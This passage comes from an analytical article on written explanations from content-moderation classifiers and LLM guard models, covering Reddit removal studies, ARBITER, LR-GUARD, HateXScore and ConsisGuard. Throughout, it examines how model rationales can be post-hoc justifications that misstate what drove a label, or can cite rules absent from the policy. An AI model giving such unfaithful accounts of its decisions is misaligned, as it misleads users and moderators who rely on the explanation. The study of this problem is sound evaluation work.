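Other studies measured behaviour instead of opinions. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts in a second 2019 study, which the forum page *Transparency in moderation really matters* summarises. Moderators were less likely to remove a user's later posts if the user had received an explanation, and explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from bots. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, reports similar results from Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu, who followed about 10,000 Reddit users. After a removal, users tended to break fewer rules and receive more upvotes, and the association was stronger if they had received an explanation or guidelines. Explanations may also benefit onlookers. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) compared similar users in two communities and found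 that those who had seen explanations of other people's removals later posted more.

The preprint *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million removal messages that Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. The researchers scored each user from 0 to 1 on "self-censorship", a sharp drop in posting after the removal. The average score was 0.072 lower after a message from a bot than after one from a moderator's personal account, and 0.085 lower than after one from a shared moderation-team account. The researchers suggest that people take a bot's message less personally. More than half of the bots' messages concerned accounts that were too new, unverified or short of reputation points, which are easy problems to accept and fix. However, the difference also appeared within each type of violation and was larger for harmful or illegal content.

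Users who received messages with causal reasons had fewer repeat violations, while those who received longer and more elaborate messages had more. The link with length was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems. This may be because moderators write longer messages to users who are already causing trouble. Everyone in the data received some explanation, so the study can't show the effect of giving an explanation compared with giving none.

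It also offers little evidence about hate speech, because only about 1% of the messages concerned harmful or illegal content. A user who forgot a required tag can correct the post once someone points out the omission, but someone who deliberately called immigrants parasites already knows what the post said. Some of the people in Jhaver and colleagues' survey had posted offensive material expecting moderators to remove it.

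Users who want to contest a decision often lack basic information. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that TikTok removes posts for "a Community Guidelines violation" without naming the rule, and that users don't know what happens after they press the appeal button. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gonçalves and colleagues in which referring people to generic guidelines lowered their sense of fairness.

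Designing explanations to raise perceived fairness is risky, though, because an explanation that persuades the author of the bakery post that she did something wrong would raise her fairness rating and prevent an appeal she would have won. A platform could test for this by randomly giving users either a generic or a specific explanation and having independent reviewers judge every removal, including those that nobody appealed. Good explanations should lead to more appeals from users whose posts broke no rule and fewer from everyone else.

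## How classifiers produce written explanations

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a token cannot depend on text that comes after it. The text of an explanation can therefore influence the label only if the model writes the explanation first, so the order of the two rules out some claims about why the model chose that label.

Classifiers produce written explanations in four main ways. Some write the label and then explain it, while others reason in writing before giving the label. A platform can also have a second model explain the first model's label. In the newest method, the model reasons in the numbers it computes internally and puts that reasoning into words only on request.

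### Label first, explanation after

Suppose a model answers "Immigrants are parasites" with the label "hate speech", followed by a sentence about a dehumanising comparison. It takes two steps:

P(label | post), then P(explanation | post, label)

The first term is the probability of each label given the post. It doesn't include the explanation, so the explanation can't have affected the label. The second term includes the label, so if the model had started with "not hate speech", it would probably have written an explanation supporting that label instead.

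An explanation written after the label may still name the words that mattered, because the model read the whole post before choosing the label. The main advantage of putting the label first is that a platform can stop the model there and generate an explanation only when it needs one.

### Reasoning first, label after

When the reasoning comes first, the two steps are:

P(reasoning | post), then P(label | post, reasoning)

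The reasoning can now change the label, but the post is still part of the input in the second step, so the model can choose the label from the post alone, without using the reasoning it has just written. Showing that the label depended on the reasoning requires a further test, such as editing the reasoning and checking whether the label changes.

Several guard models reason before they give a verdict. *RSafe* (2025) describes one that writes out a reasoning path first and that its developers trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is another. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (October 2025) describes an internal test in which the model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of the texts and the smaller one on 43.6%, compared with 43.2%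 for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for a model that OpenAI uses internally.

The 46.3% sounds worse than it is. If there were ten policies and errors on each were independent, a model that applied each policy correctly 92.6% of the time would get about the same score. (OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies.)

OpenAI did not directly optimise the reasoning text, because it wants developers to be able to see how the model interprets a policy. Rewarding the model for reasoning that looks right could produce tidier but less informative text. However, OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the developer's policy. A platform that pasted the reasoning into a statement of reasons might therefore cite a rule it doesn't have. OpenAI recommends the models for internal classification, not for direct interaction with end users.

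### A second model explains the label

Many platforms already have a fast classifier that returns only a score. The easiest way to add explanations is to give the post and the label to a language model and ask for a justification. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about a similar arrangement.

The explanation can't have influenced the label here either. The second model has even less information about the decision than a model that explains its own label, because it receives the post and the label but nothing from inside the classifier.

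A second model can also write its explanation before the classifier decides. In *TARGE*, Hashir et al. (2025) had the language model Mistral-7B identify the features of a post that indicate hate speech. Their classifier then received two numerical representations joined together, one of those features and one of the whole post. Hashir et al. argue that this aligns the explanations with the classifier's reasoning. The extracted features can affect the label, but the classifier can still base its decision on the representation of the whole post alone.

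### Learning from justifications

Guard models usually learn to write explanations from a larger teacher model. The teacher writes an explanation for each training example, and the guard model learns to reproduce it along with the label. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps in total. *ThinkGuard* (2025) trained a smaller guard model on a stronger language model's critiques, which justify the safety labels.

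Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, object that developers often give the teacher the correct label along with the prompt and ask it to justify that label. This ensures that every explanation leads to the right answer, even for examples the teacher would have got wrong on its own. But the student then learns from explanations written to fit a known label. When it later writes its reasoning before its label, it appears to be working out the answer, which the teacher did not do in the explanations the student learned to imitate.

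Label errors like those in HateXplain make this worse. A teacher model given a wrong label has to generate a reason for it, and the student model is then trained on that reason as if it were sound.

Reinforcement learning avoids training on the teacher's justifications, but it doesn't necessarily make the label depend on the reasoning. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct label gets the same reward whether the reasoning supports or contradicts it.

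### An argument for every label

Models can also write justifications for wrong labels, and *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) uses this ability. For each of a small number of labelled posts from HateXplain and Latent Hatred, a language model explained why the correct label applied, and then why each incorrect label applied. With HateXplain's three labels, 100 posts yield 300 explanations, 200 of them for wrong labels.

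The next step was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. In each pair, the better answer was the explanation with the correct label, and the worse one was an explanation with an incorrect label. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, had reached an F1 of 0.58 on HateXplain after ordinary training on 256 posts per label. Preference optimisation on the same posts raised this to 0.64.

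In some experiments, Nghiem and colleagues gave a model a single label for a post and asked it to explain "step-by-step" why the post should receive that label. They tested this prompt with two models on 384 HateXplain posts, using the correct labels. Both models kept to the given label for 342 posts. For the other 42, at least one model used its own label instead.

If a model can explain why "Immigrants opened a bakery on our street" is normal, why it is offensive and why it is hate speech, at most one of those explanations can describe how it would have decided. A fluent argument for "hate speech" is therefore weak evidence that the post is hate speech, and even weaker evidence that the argument produced the label. GPT-3's arguments for both verdicts in the study by Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion.

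Preference optimisation makes correct labels and their explanations more likely, but it doesn't check whether an explanation describes what the model relied on. Nghiem and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini judged over 96% of the finished models' explanations to support their labels. A model that can write a consistent explanation for any label would score well on this measure regardless of what determined its choice of label.

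Such justifications can still be useful for training. The researchers trained the other model, a version of T5, on explanations that Llama had written for labels it was given. T5's F1 on HateXplain rose from 0.60 to 0.66, compared with 0.62 when it learned from the same number of posts with explanations it had written itself. An explanation written after the fact may well contain information about the post that helps a student model classify others.

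### With and without the answer

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the explanations a teacher model writes when it is given the correct label with those it writes without it. The models had to judge whether an image would persuade people to act on a message such as "Make coffee at home", which is a different task from moderation.

Four teacher models explained the same images twice, once with the correct label and once without it. The two explanations were on average 91.6% similar in meaning, although their wording differed considerably. The label appeared to make little difference.

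But the researchers kept only the cases in which the teacher chose the correct label on its own, where being told the label should matter least. The concern is with cases where the teacher would have chosen a different label and has to justify the one it was given. Also, two texts about the same image and message will probably get a fairly high similarity score whatever reasons they contain.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the evidence cited in the label-conditioned explanations affected the teachers' decisions. Editing images to weaken that evidence lowered the teacher's confidence in its original answer in 74.5% of cases. Irrelevant edits lowered it in 53.5%, about what one would expect if confidence rose or fell at random. So the explanations tended to name things that affected the decision. This test, too, covered only images that the teachers had judged correctly, and the researchers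 concede that they can't rule out that the explanations were justifications made after the fact.

The results for the student models are more worrying. After training on label-conditioned explanations, the students' reasoning supported their own answers about nine percentage points more often than before. But weakening the cited evidence lowered their confidence less often than it had before training, on average across the four students. The researchers suggest that the teachers, which had instructions to mention many kinds of visual evidence, taught the students to mention unimportant details too. Training can therefore make explanations more consistent with the model's answers while tying them less closely to how it decides, though whether this also happens in moderation is an open question.

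### Arguing both sides before deciding

For ARBITER, a guard model published in July 2026, Islam and colleagues had the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, read each training prompt without its label. The model writes the strongest case that the prompt is safe and, separately, the strongest case that it is unsafe, then a "deliberation" that compares the two. Each case is limited to 24 tokens and the deliberation to 40.

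The finished model goes through the same stages for a new prompt, then names the winning side, writes the final label, and quotes the words that make the prompt unsafe. Both cases and the deliberation come before the label, so they can influence it. The list of quoted words comes after the label and can't, but the words themselves may well have influenced it, since the model had already read them in the prompt.

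Each training example ends with the winner and the correct label, both taken from the dataset rather than from the deliberation. If the base model's deliberation favoured the wrong side, the training text may, for example, contain an argument for "safe" followed by "Winner: unsafe". Islam and colleagues counteract this by adding a term to the training that pulls the model's internal representation of the deliberation towards the correct side, but this apparently works only in part.

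Two annotators read the finished model's output for 200 prompts. The deliberation agreed with the final label in about 85% of cases and with the correct label in about 80%. In the roughly 30 cases where the deliberation and final label didn't agree, some deliberations may have run out of space before reaching a conclusion. On the full test set, the model mislabels about 14% of safe prompts and 14% of unsafe ones, so its labels seem to be right slightly more often than its deliberations. Some of the labels must therefore come from something other than the deliberation, perhaps directly from the prompt.

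The stated winner matched the final label in 99.5% of cases. A platform that checked only whether those two agree would miss nearly all the mismatches.

### Reasoning that stays in hidden states

Writing out two cases and a deliberation takes time. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, October 2026) presented a successor called LR-GUARD, which reasons without writing it out. It keeps the reasoning in hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for every token it processes.

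LR-GUARD adds 32 special tokens, which contain no words, to the end of the prompt. Eight stand in for the argument that the prompt is safe, eight for the argument that it is unsafe, and sixteen for the deliberation. During training, ARBITER is the teacher, and LR-GUARD learns to make its hidden states at each group of tokens resemble those ARBITER had while writing the corresponding text. LR-GUARD processes all 32 tokens in a single pass, then writes the winner, the label and the quoted words.

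If someone asks for LR-GUARD's reasoning, a separate set of trained weights uses the stored hidden states to write out the two cases and the deliberation. This text is produced after the decision and doesn't affect it, so LR-GUARD is a label-first system with respect to its written explanations. At most, the text could report reasoning that took place earlier in the hidden states.

Islam and colleagues show that the reconstructed text closely resembles ARBITER's. Average similarity in meaning ranged from 0.83 to 0.89 across models and datasets, where 1 is the maximum. One annotator compared 100 examples and found that 72 preserved the essential reasoning of all three parts.

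This resemblance doesn't show what caused LR-GUARD's label. ARBITER's text was the training target, so a high score means that LR-GUARD learned to write what ARBITER would have written. ARBITER is a different model, and its deliberations don't always match its own labels. The weights that generate the text also have access to the prompt as well as the slots. Given "How do I kill the lights?", they could produce a passable case for each side from the prompt alone. Blanking the slots and checking whether the text changes would help show whether the text depends on them.

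The reconstructed deliberation agreed with LR-GUARD's final label in only 85 of the same 100 examples. In the other 15, a moderator who asked for the reasoning would not get an explanation of the decision LR-GUARD made.

The researchers also tested whether the slots affect the label. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced the hidden states in all 32 slots, at every layer, with those from another prompt of similar length that the model had classified correctly. The model's confidence in the correct answer generally fell when the other prompt had the opposite label and rose on average when it had the same label.

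This is good evidence that the slots influence the decision, which resemblance to ARBITER can't show, but it isn't evidence that they contain the arguments in the reconstructed text. If the slots held reasoning about how to kill the lights, replacing it with reasoning about some other harmless prompt should have made the model less confident. Instead, it became more confident. That would make sense if the slots mostly carry a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" and little about why. (The replacements all came from correctly classified prompts, which may have given them an unusually clear verdict.) Because the researchers swapped all the slots together, the results also can't show whether the two cases and the deliberation serve different functions.

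Other guard models from 2026 also reason in hidden states. Islam and colleagues cite CoLaGuard, LatentGuard and LPG, whose developers report speeds about 9 to 13 times faster than versions that write out their reasoning. LatentGuard can produce a short summary for auditors, but most such systems don't show their reasoning once deployed.

### What explaining does to accuracy and speed

Many developers of reasoning guard models claim that writing explanations improves the models' labels. Liu and colleagues report that the largest GuardReasoner model beat Llama Guard 3, a guard model of the same size that doesn't reason, by 20.84% in F1 on average. But the two models were also trained on different data. In a comparison by Islam and colleagues, GuardReasoner scored 89.0% on the WildGuardMix dataset, while WildGuard, which also doesn't reason, scored 88.9%.

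ARBITER allows a better comparison, because its developers trained the same base model with and without reasoning. They also varied how training weighs mistakes. Standard training averages the error over all tokens, so a one-word label counts for very little beside up to 88 tokens of argument. Their new loss, the quantity that training minimises, averages the error within each part of the output first and then adds the parts up:

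loss = 1.0 × label + 1.0 × quoted words + 0.5 × winner + 0.1 × reasoning + 0.1 × formatting + 0.2 × alignment

The last term pulls the deliberation towards the correct side. The table gives the F1 score for unsafe prompts when the training and test data come from the same dataset.

| Reasoning and loss | AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reasoning, standard loss | 83.94% | 87.95% | 81.25% |
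| Ordinary reasoning, standard loss | 83.63% | 87.37% | 52.61% |
| Both sides, standard loss | 77.83% | 84.02% | 70.80% |
| Ordinary reasoning, new loss | 86.77% | 89.22% | 83.31% |
| Both sides, new loss (ARBITER) | 87.09% | 88.87% | 82.16% |

With the standard loss, reasoning made the labels worse on all three datasets, and much worse on ToxicChat. The reasoning models overtook the one without reasoning only with the new loss. Islam and colleagues don't report a model trained with the new loss but without reasoning, so the improvement may come from the loss, the reasoning or both. Arguing both sides did no better than ordinary reasoning on two of the three datasets. Its advantage was clearer on data from other sources, where ARBITER beat the model without reasoning in five of six comparisons, by 0.2 to 6.3 points.

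The new loss also gives the reasoning only a tenth of the label's weight. This is sensible for a classifier, but training then does little to correct a poor argument that reaches the right label.

In the persuasion study, asking untrained models to reason before answering lowered accuracy for three of the four, by up to 8.3 percentage points. Training on explanations then brought accuracy to about the same level as training on labels alone. OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. With gpt-oss-safeguard, however, a developer can change the policy without collecting new examples.

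Explaining can help, especially on unfamiliar data, but it doesn't do so reliably. The added delay is more certain. ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 for a model without reasoning. Islam and colleagues cite another study in which unrestricted reasoning increased response time by 171%, and reasoning limited to a single sentence increased it by 35%.

LR-GUARD saves most of this time. When processing 50 prompts at once, it took 0.061 seconds per prompt, or 0.145 if it also wrote out the reasoning, compared with 0.664 for ARBITER. Its labels were about as accurate as ARBITER's, and slightly better on two of the three datasets. The benefit of ARBITER's reasoning, whatever its size, evidently doesn't depend on writing it out for each prompt.

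Slow reasoning takes too much compute for a large platform to use on every post. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning model should assess, and sometimes runs that model in the background so that users don't have to wait. A platform could use even less compute by letting a fast classifier decide everything and writing explanations only for the posts it restricts, which are the ones that need a statement of reasons under Article 17. But then every explanation would be written after the decision, so its text couldn't have influenced the decision.

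## Checking the explanation against the label, the policy and the post

An explanation written after a decision can't have influenced that decision, but it can still contradict it. It can also quote words that aren't in the post or cite a rule that isn't in the policy. A platform can look for these errors without knowing how the classifier works, because it has the explanation, the label, the policy and the post.

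If the rationale concludes that a post is harmless but the label is "hate speech", the rationale is not a good account of why the model chose that label. Passing the check shows much less than failing it, because a model can write a fitting explanation for a decision it made on other grounds.

### Four marks for one explanation

HateXScore, the set of metrics by Hu and Lee, gives each explanation four scores between 0 and 1 and averages them. Two of the scores depend on whether the model labelled the post "hateful" or "non-hateful".

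| Part | How the mark is set |
| --- | --- |
| Conclusion | 1 if the explanation states a conclusion, such as "text is hateful"; otherwise 0 |
| Quotation | For a hateful verdict, the change in the model's probability of "hateful" when a placeholder replaces the quoted words. For a non-hateful verdict, 1 minus that change. Always 0 if the explanation quotes nothing or the whole post |
| Target | 1 if the explanation mentions a group from the chosen list of protected groups and, for hateful posts, links it to the hateful content; otherwise 0 |
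| Consistency | For a hateful verdict, 1 if the quotation mark is at least 0.3 and the target mark is 1. For a non-hateful verdict, 1 if the quotation mark is below 0.3 and the target mark is 0. Otherwise 0 |

Suppose the explanation for a decision on the post "Immigrants are parasites" quotes "are parasites", names immigrants as the target and concludes that the post is hateful. The table shows how this explanation scores for two imaginary classifiers that both give the post a probability of 0.93. The first responds to the word "Immigrants" and the second to the comparison with parasites.

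| | Reacts to "Immigrants" | Reacts to the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability without "are parasites" | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Conclusion | 1 | 1 |
| Quotation | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Target | 1 | 1 |
| Consistency | 0 | 1 |
| HateXScore | 2.03 / 4 = 0.51 | 3.80 / 4 = 0.95 |

Both columns contain the same explanation, so a check that only involved reading it would give both classifiers the same mark. The mark for the quotation differs between them because calculating it requires running the classifier again. For hateful verdicts, this mark is essentially comprehensiveness, the drop in the classifier's score when the evidence is removed, except that Hu and Lee ignore whether the score rises or falls.

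A check that ignores whether masking the quoted words raises or lowers the probability can accept a quotation that counted against the verdict. Suppose a model gives "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" a 0.55 probability of being hateful, labels it hateful, and quotes "It's nonsense" as its evidence. If masking those words raises the probability to 0.95, the quotation scores 0.40, the size of the change, and passes the threshold.

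Hu and Lee tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.3 to give credit for partly faithful quotations. The models' ranking stayed similar at thresholds up to 0.3. This standard is lenient, since a quotation passes if masking it lowers the probability from 0.93 to 0.63, which would usually still mean "hateful".

A single fault can lower two of an explanation's marks. Hu and Lee tested the metric on an explanation that had a perfect score and quoted the slur "white trash". When they changed the quotation to "white bubble", the mark for quotation fell to 0 and the mark for consistency also fell, which reduced the total from 1 to 0.5. Removing the reference to white people from the original explanation also halved the score, by lowering the marks for target and consistency.

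### Accurate models with poor quotations

Hu and Lee gave seven language models a definition of hate speech and asked each for an explanation followed by a conclusion. They used six datasets in English, Chinese and Korean. These are some of the results for HateXplain:

| Model | Accuracy | Quotation | HateXScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.766 | 0.677 | 0.881 |
| Llama 8B | 0.635 | 0.640 | 0.827 |
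| Mistral 7B | 0.670 | 0.195 | 0.583 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.310 | 0.294 | 0.566 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.555 | 0.447 | 0.732 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.571 | 0.365 | 0.723 |

Mistral labelled slightly more posts correctly than Llama, but its score for quotations was less than a third of Llama's. A platform that considered only accuracy would choose the model whose quotations are less informative about its decisions.

Accuracy rose by 0.26 from the smallest Gemma model to the largest, while the quotation score rose by only 0.07. Hu and Lee take this as a sign that larger models memorise more without reasoning better. But the middle model had the highest quotation score of the three on five of the six datasets, which complicates that reading. The smallest model's accuracy of 0.310 is also suspect, because the paper reports an F1 of 0.556 for it, and no two-way classifier can have both figures on the same posts. Comparing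 the two larger models is therefore safer. The largest was more accurate than the middle one on five datasets, but its quotation score was lower on five.

Hu and Lee also don't explain how they obtained the probabilities, which a prompted model's written verdict doesn't include.

A model can get a high HateXScore even when many of its labels are wrong. When Hu and Lee added two worked examples to the prompt, GPT-4o's HateXScore on the HASOC dataset rose from 0.832 to 0.933, while its accuracy fell from 0.562 to 0.504. About half the posts in HASOC are hateful, so guessing would have been about as accurate. Hu and Lee present the metric as a complement to accuracy, and this result shows why a platform would need both.

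### What the four marks leave out

The first part, which Hu and Lee call the "Hate-Type Check", searches the explanation for a stated conclusion. It does not check the hate type, so an explanation would get the same mark whether it described the comparison with parasites as a threat or as dehumanising.

Nearly every explanation on the English datasets passes this check, so it adds 0.25 to almost every total. It does distinguish between models in other languages. Llama scored 0.466 on this check for the Korean dataset KOLD, probably because it often failed to produce the expected closing phrase, which is a formatting fault rather than a reasoning fault.

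The target mark has a different gap. The formula requires the group to appear in the explanation and on the list of protected groups, but the group does not have to appear in the post. An explanation could give immigrants as the target of "Artists are parasites" and still get the mark. Checking whether the post mentions the group would catch this, but it would also penalise explanations that correctly identify a group the post only implies.

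The formulas work worst for posts that the model classifies as harmless. Suppose a good classifier gives "Immigrants opened a bakery on our street" a 0.04 probability of being hateful. Its explanation quotes "opened a bakery", says that the post doesn't attack immigrants, and concludes that the text is non-hateful. Masking the quoted words changes the probability by 0.01, so the mark for the quotation is 0.99. The mark for the target is 1 because the explanation mentions immigrants.

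The consistency mark, however, is 0. An explanation of a non-hateful verdict passes the consistency check only if its mark for quotation is below 0.3, and this one's is 0.99. It must also name no protected group. The total is 2.99 / 4, or 0.75, the most any explanation of a non-hateful verdict can get. "The text is non-hateful", with no reasons given, passes the consistency check and gets 0.5 overall.

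The quotation score is also wrong for counter speech. A good classifier might give "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" a probability of 0.10, and 0.90 once "It's nonsense" is masked. An explanation should quote those two words because they make the post harmless, but the quotation score is only 0.20 because masking them changes the probability by 0.80.

The results in the paper can't have come from the consistency rule as printed. Under that rule, an explanation that names a group can be consistent only if the verdict is "hateful". GPT-4o's explanations on KOLD got a target mark of 0.997 and a consistency mark of 0.980, so it must have called at least 97.7% of the posts hateful. Since KOLD has 2,000 hateful and 2,000 harmless posts, GPT-4o's accuracy could not have exceeded 52.3%, but the paper reports 74.1%.

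The software presumably applies some other rule to harmless posts, but readers can't easily find out what it is because the paper mentions a codebase without giving an address for it. A sensible rule would require that masking the quotation has little effect and that the explanation doesn't describe any protected group as under attack, with an exception for words that reject an insult. The marks are easiest to interpret for hateful verdicts, but the published averages combine hateful and harmless verdicts.

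One of the paper's examples shows the confusion. A post demands cutting immigration by at least 75%. The dataset labels it hateful, but the model's explanation describes it as a political opinion that attacks nobody. The paper's table scores this explanation 0 for quotation and 1 for target, while the discussion reverses the two scores. The overall score is 0.5 either way, and Hu and Lee treat the explanation as weak. One could equally argue that it correctly distinguishes a policy demand from an attack on people.

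### What three raters could see

Hu and Lee compared the metric with human judgement on a sample of 600 of GPT-4o's explanations, half for posts labelled hateful and half for posts labelled non-hateful. Three people with experience in hate speech moderation read each post with the model's verdict and explanation. They judged whether the quoted words were relevant and influenced the verdict, whether the explanation named the right group, and whether the post was hateful.

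Fleiss' kappa among the raters was 0.758 for quotations and 0.731 for targets. When Hu and Lee added the metric as a fourth rater, counting a quotation score above 0.3 as a "yes", kappa rose slightly to 0.783 and 0.746. So the metric agreed with the raters at least as well as they agreed with one another.

But the raters could not tell whether the quoted words influenced the verdict, because they had no access to the model's probabilities and couldn't run it on the post with those words masked. They could only judge plausibility, meaning whether the words looked like good grounds for the verdict. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it.

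For hateful posts, the agreement is still useful because it shows that the words that changed GPT-4o's probability when masked were usually words that people also considered relevant. It shows very little for non-hateful verdicts, where any partial quotation counts as a "yes" unless masking it changes the probability by 0.7 or more. The metric and the raters may agree on those verdicts simply because the explanation contains a quotation.

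Hu and Lee (2026), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, add that the raters worked in person for the local average wage, and that the paper doesn't report how they were recruited. There were only three raters, and all 600 explanations came from one model. Mistral's explanations, which scored much lower on quotation, would have been a harder test of whether people notice when a quotation has no effect.

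Hu and Lee also looked at posts where GPT-4o's verdict differed from the dataset's label. The raters sided with the model 74.8% of the time when the explanation scored above 0.5, and with the dataset 77.3% of the time when it scored 0.5 or less. Hu and Lee conclude that a high score can help find wrong labels. One clear error is Latent Hatred's non-hateful label for the post "hate white people".

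However, the raters had read the model's explanation before they gave their own verdict, and it may have swayed them, as GPT-3's arguments swayed crowdworkers. Explanations that quote the post and name a group are probably more persuasive than those that do neither. Asking other raters to judge the same posts without explanations would show how many of the labels were wrong. Until then, a high score is a reason to check a label but not to replace it.

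### When the rationale and the label part ways

HateXScore doesn't test whether the reasoning in an explanation leads to its conclusion. A model could argue at length that a post is harmless, finish with "the text is hateful", and still pass the conclusion check. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, study this fault in guard models that reason before they give a label. (They are a different team from the one that tested GPT-3's arguments.) They call it the "deliberation-to-enforcement gap" and distinguish two directions:

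- Under-enforcement: the rationale recognises harm, but the label is "safe". For example, the model writes that a post dehumanises immigrants and then lets it through.
- Over-enforcement: the rationale finds nothing wrong, but the label is "unsafe". For example, the model writes that a post only reports the opening of a bakery and then flags it.

A moderator who reviews flagged posts would notice over-enforcement quickly, because the explanation contradicts the flag. Under-enforcement is harder to catch, since moderators rarely read explanations of posts the software has allowed. To find it, a platform would have to search the explanations for its "safe" labels for descriptions of harm.

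To measure the gap, Wang and colleagues have a language model give two scores. Policy grounding measures whether the rationale applies the policy correctly to the text. Decision entailment measures whether the label follows from the rationale. The overall score is a weighted average:

consistency = λ × policy grounding + (1 − λ) × decision entailment

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Both scores are necessary. If a model writes that "Artists are parasites" is hate speech because the policy protects artists, the label follows from the rationale, but the policy contains no such protection. Entailment is high and grounding is low. If it writes that "Immigrants are parasites" breaks the rule on dehumanising comparisons and then labels the post "safe", grounding is high and entailment is low.

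The policy in the experiments has 25 categories across eight areas of risk, including hate speech, crime and privacy. The judge scores entailment from 1 to 10. A rationale that points to the opposite label gets 1 to 3, and one that fully supports its label gets 10. The judge also deducts two points for each type of harm the rationale misses, and three if the rationale calls a text harmful only because of one neutral word. A short rationale that supports its label can therefore score worse than a thorough one, so a small difference between two models' scores may not mean that one model's rationales contradict their labels more often.

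### Training a guard model to follow its own rationale

ConsisGuard is also the name of the guard model that Wang and colleagues trained to close the gap. Training has two stages.

The first stage again uses label-conditioned training, but adds a filter. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the policy, a text and the correct label, and writes a rationale. The paper's description of this step includes the label, but the printed prompt has no place for it. The judge scores each rationale, and the researchers discard those below a threshold. The guard model then learns to reproduce the remaining rationales and their labels.

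The second stage acts on the model's internal computations. Wang and colleagues use causal tracing, a method that finds the components of a model with the greatest effect on a given output. They look for the attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in writing the rationale, and separately for those most involved in choosing the label. Adding up the average activity of each set gives two lists of numbers, v_R for the rationale and v_Y for the label. The researchers compute the same lists from highly consistent examples, v_R* and v_Y*, and train the model to reduce this quantity:

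‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η ‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²

The first two terms pull each list towards its reference. The third, with weight η, keeps the difference between the lists close to the difference in the consistent examples. A further term limits how far the model moves from the result of the first stage.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version on users' prompts and on chatbots' replies. In the last row, direct preference optimisation replaces the second stage.

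| Training | F1, prompts | Consistency, prompts | F1, replies | Consistency, replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.94% | 8.02 | 68.05% | 8.42 |
| Without the first stage | 75.90% | 9.13 | 77.85% | 9.30 |
| Without the second stage | 81.10% | 9.11 | 80.78% | 9.09 |
| Both stages | 81.58% | 9.39 | 81.65% | 9.41 |
| Preference optimisation | 80.69% | 9.65 | 80.88% | 9.71 |

The first stage accounts for most of the improvement in detection. Adding the second stage raises F1 by less than one percentage point and consistency by about 0.3. The finished model scores higher than the larger GuardReasoner model by 0.76 points on prompts and 0.43 on replies.

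A difference of 0.3 in consistency is hard to interpret. The untrained model scores 8.02 for consistency on prompts in one of the paper's comparisons and 8.39 in another, although its F1 is identical in both. If the judge's scores for the same model can differ by 0.37, the second stage's contribution may be partly noise. Wang and colleagues do report that under- and over-enforcement both became less frequent, which is easier to understand than an average out of 10 and more useful to a platform.

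Choosing heads by causal tracing seems to help, since applying the second stage to randomly selected heads, or to the model's final layer, improved F1 less. But this doesn't show that the label now depends on the rationale. The training brings two patterns of activity closer to those in consistent examples, and a model could show both patterns while still choosing its label directly from the post.

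### More consistent, less accurate

Preference optimisation produced the most consistent model in the table, but its F1 was lower than ConsisGuard's by 0.89 points on prompts and 0.77 on replies. KTO, another preference method, had a consistency of 9.46 on replies, slightly above ConsisGuard's, but its F1 was 76.28%, more than five points lower. On prompts, KTO scored below ConsisGuard on both measures.

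This is possible because a model's rationale and label can agree with each other and both be wrong. If the model misreads the bakery post as a complaint about immigrants taking over the street, writes a rationale to that effect and flags the post, the label follows from the rationale. Training the model to avoid contradictions doesn't correct the misreading.

Removing the policy-grounding score from the first-stage filter lowered the finished model's F1 by 1.7 points on prompts and 1.6 on replies, while removing the entailment score lowered it by 0.7 on both. So whether the training rationales apply the policy correctly seems to matter more than whether they match their labels. This may be because most of them matched anyway, since the teacher had the label when it wrote them.

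A language model judge gives all of these consistency scores, and the same kind of score is used to select the training data and grade the result. If the judge gives higher scores to a certain style of rationale, the filter keeps examples in that style, the guard model learns it, and the judge then scores the guard model highly for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may inherit the judge's bias and recommend broader validation by people and by several judges.

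Evidence for this concern comes from Vecchi and colleagues, who found that reward models favour sanitised explanations. A judge with the same preference would discard rationales that spell out the stereotype. A platform could test its judge with pairs of rationales that differ only in whether they spell out the stereotype, or with rationales paired with the wrong label.

Even an imperfect judge can help decide which cases to review. When Wang and colleagues grouped texts by consistency score, F1 was lower in the less consistent groups. It is therefore reasonable to send a case to a person when the rationale contradicts the label. The person doesn't need to know which of the two reflects how the model decided.

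### A rationale that predicts the verdict

*READER* is a model that detects AI-written text. This is a different task from moderation, but the output has the same form, a rationale followed by a verdict. Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the model first on 19,684 rationales from GPT-5 and then, by reinforcement learning, on about 77,000 texts labelled only "human" or "AI". It correctly identified the source of 95.3% of the test texts.

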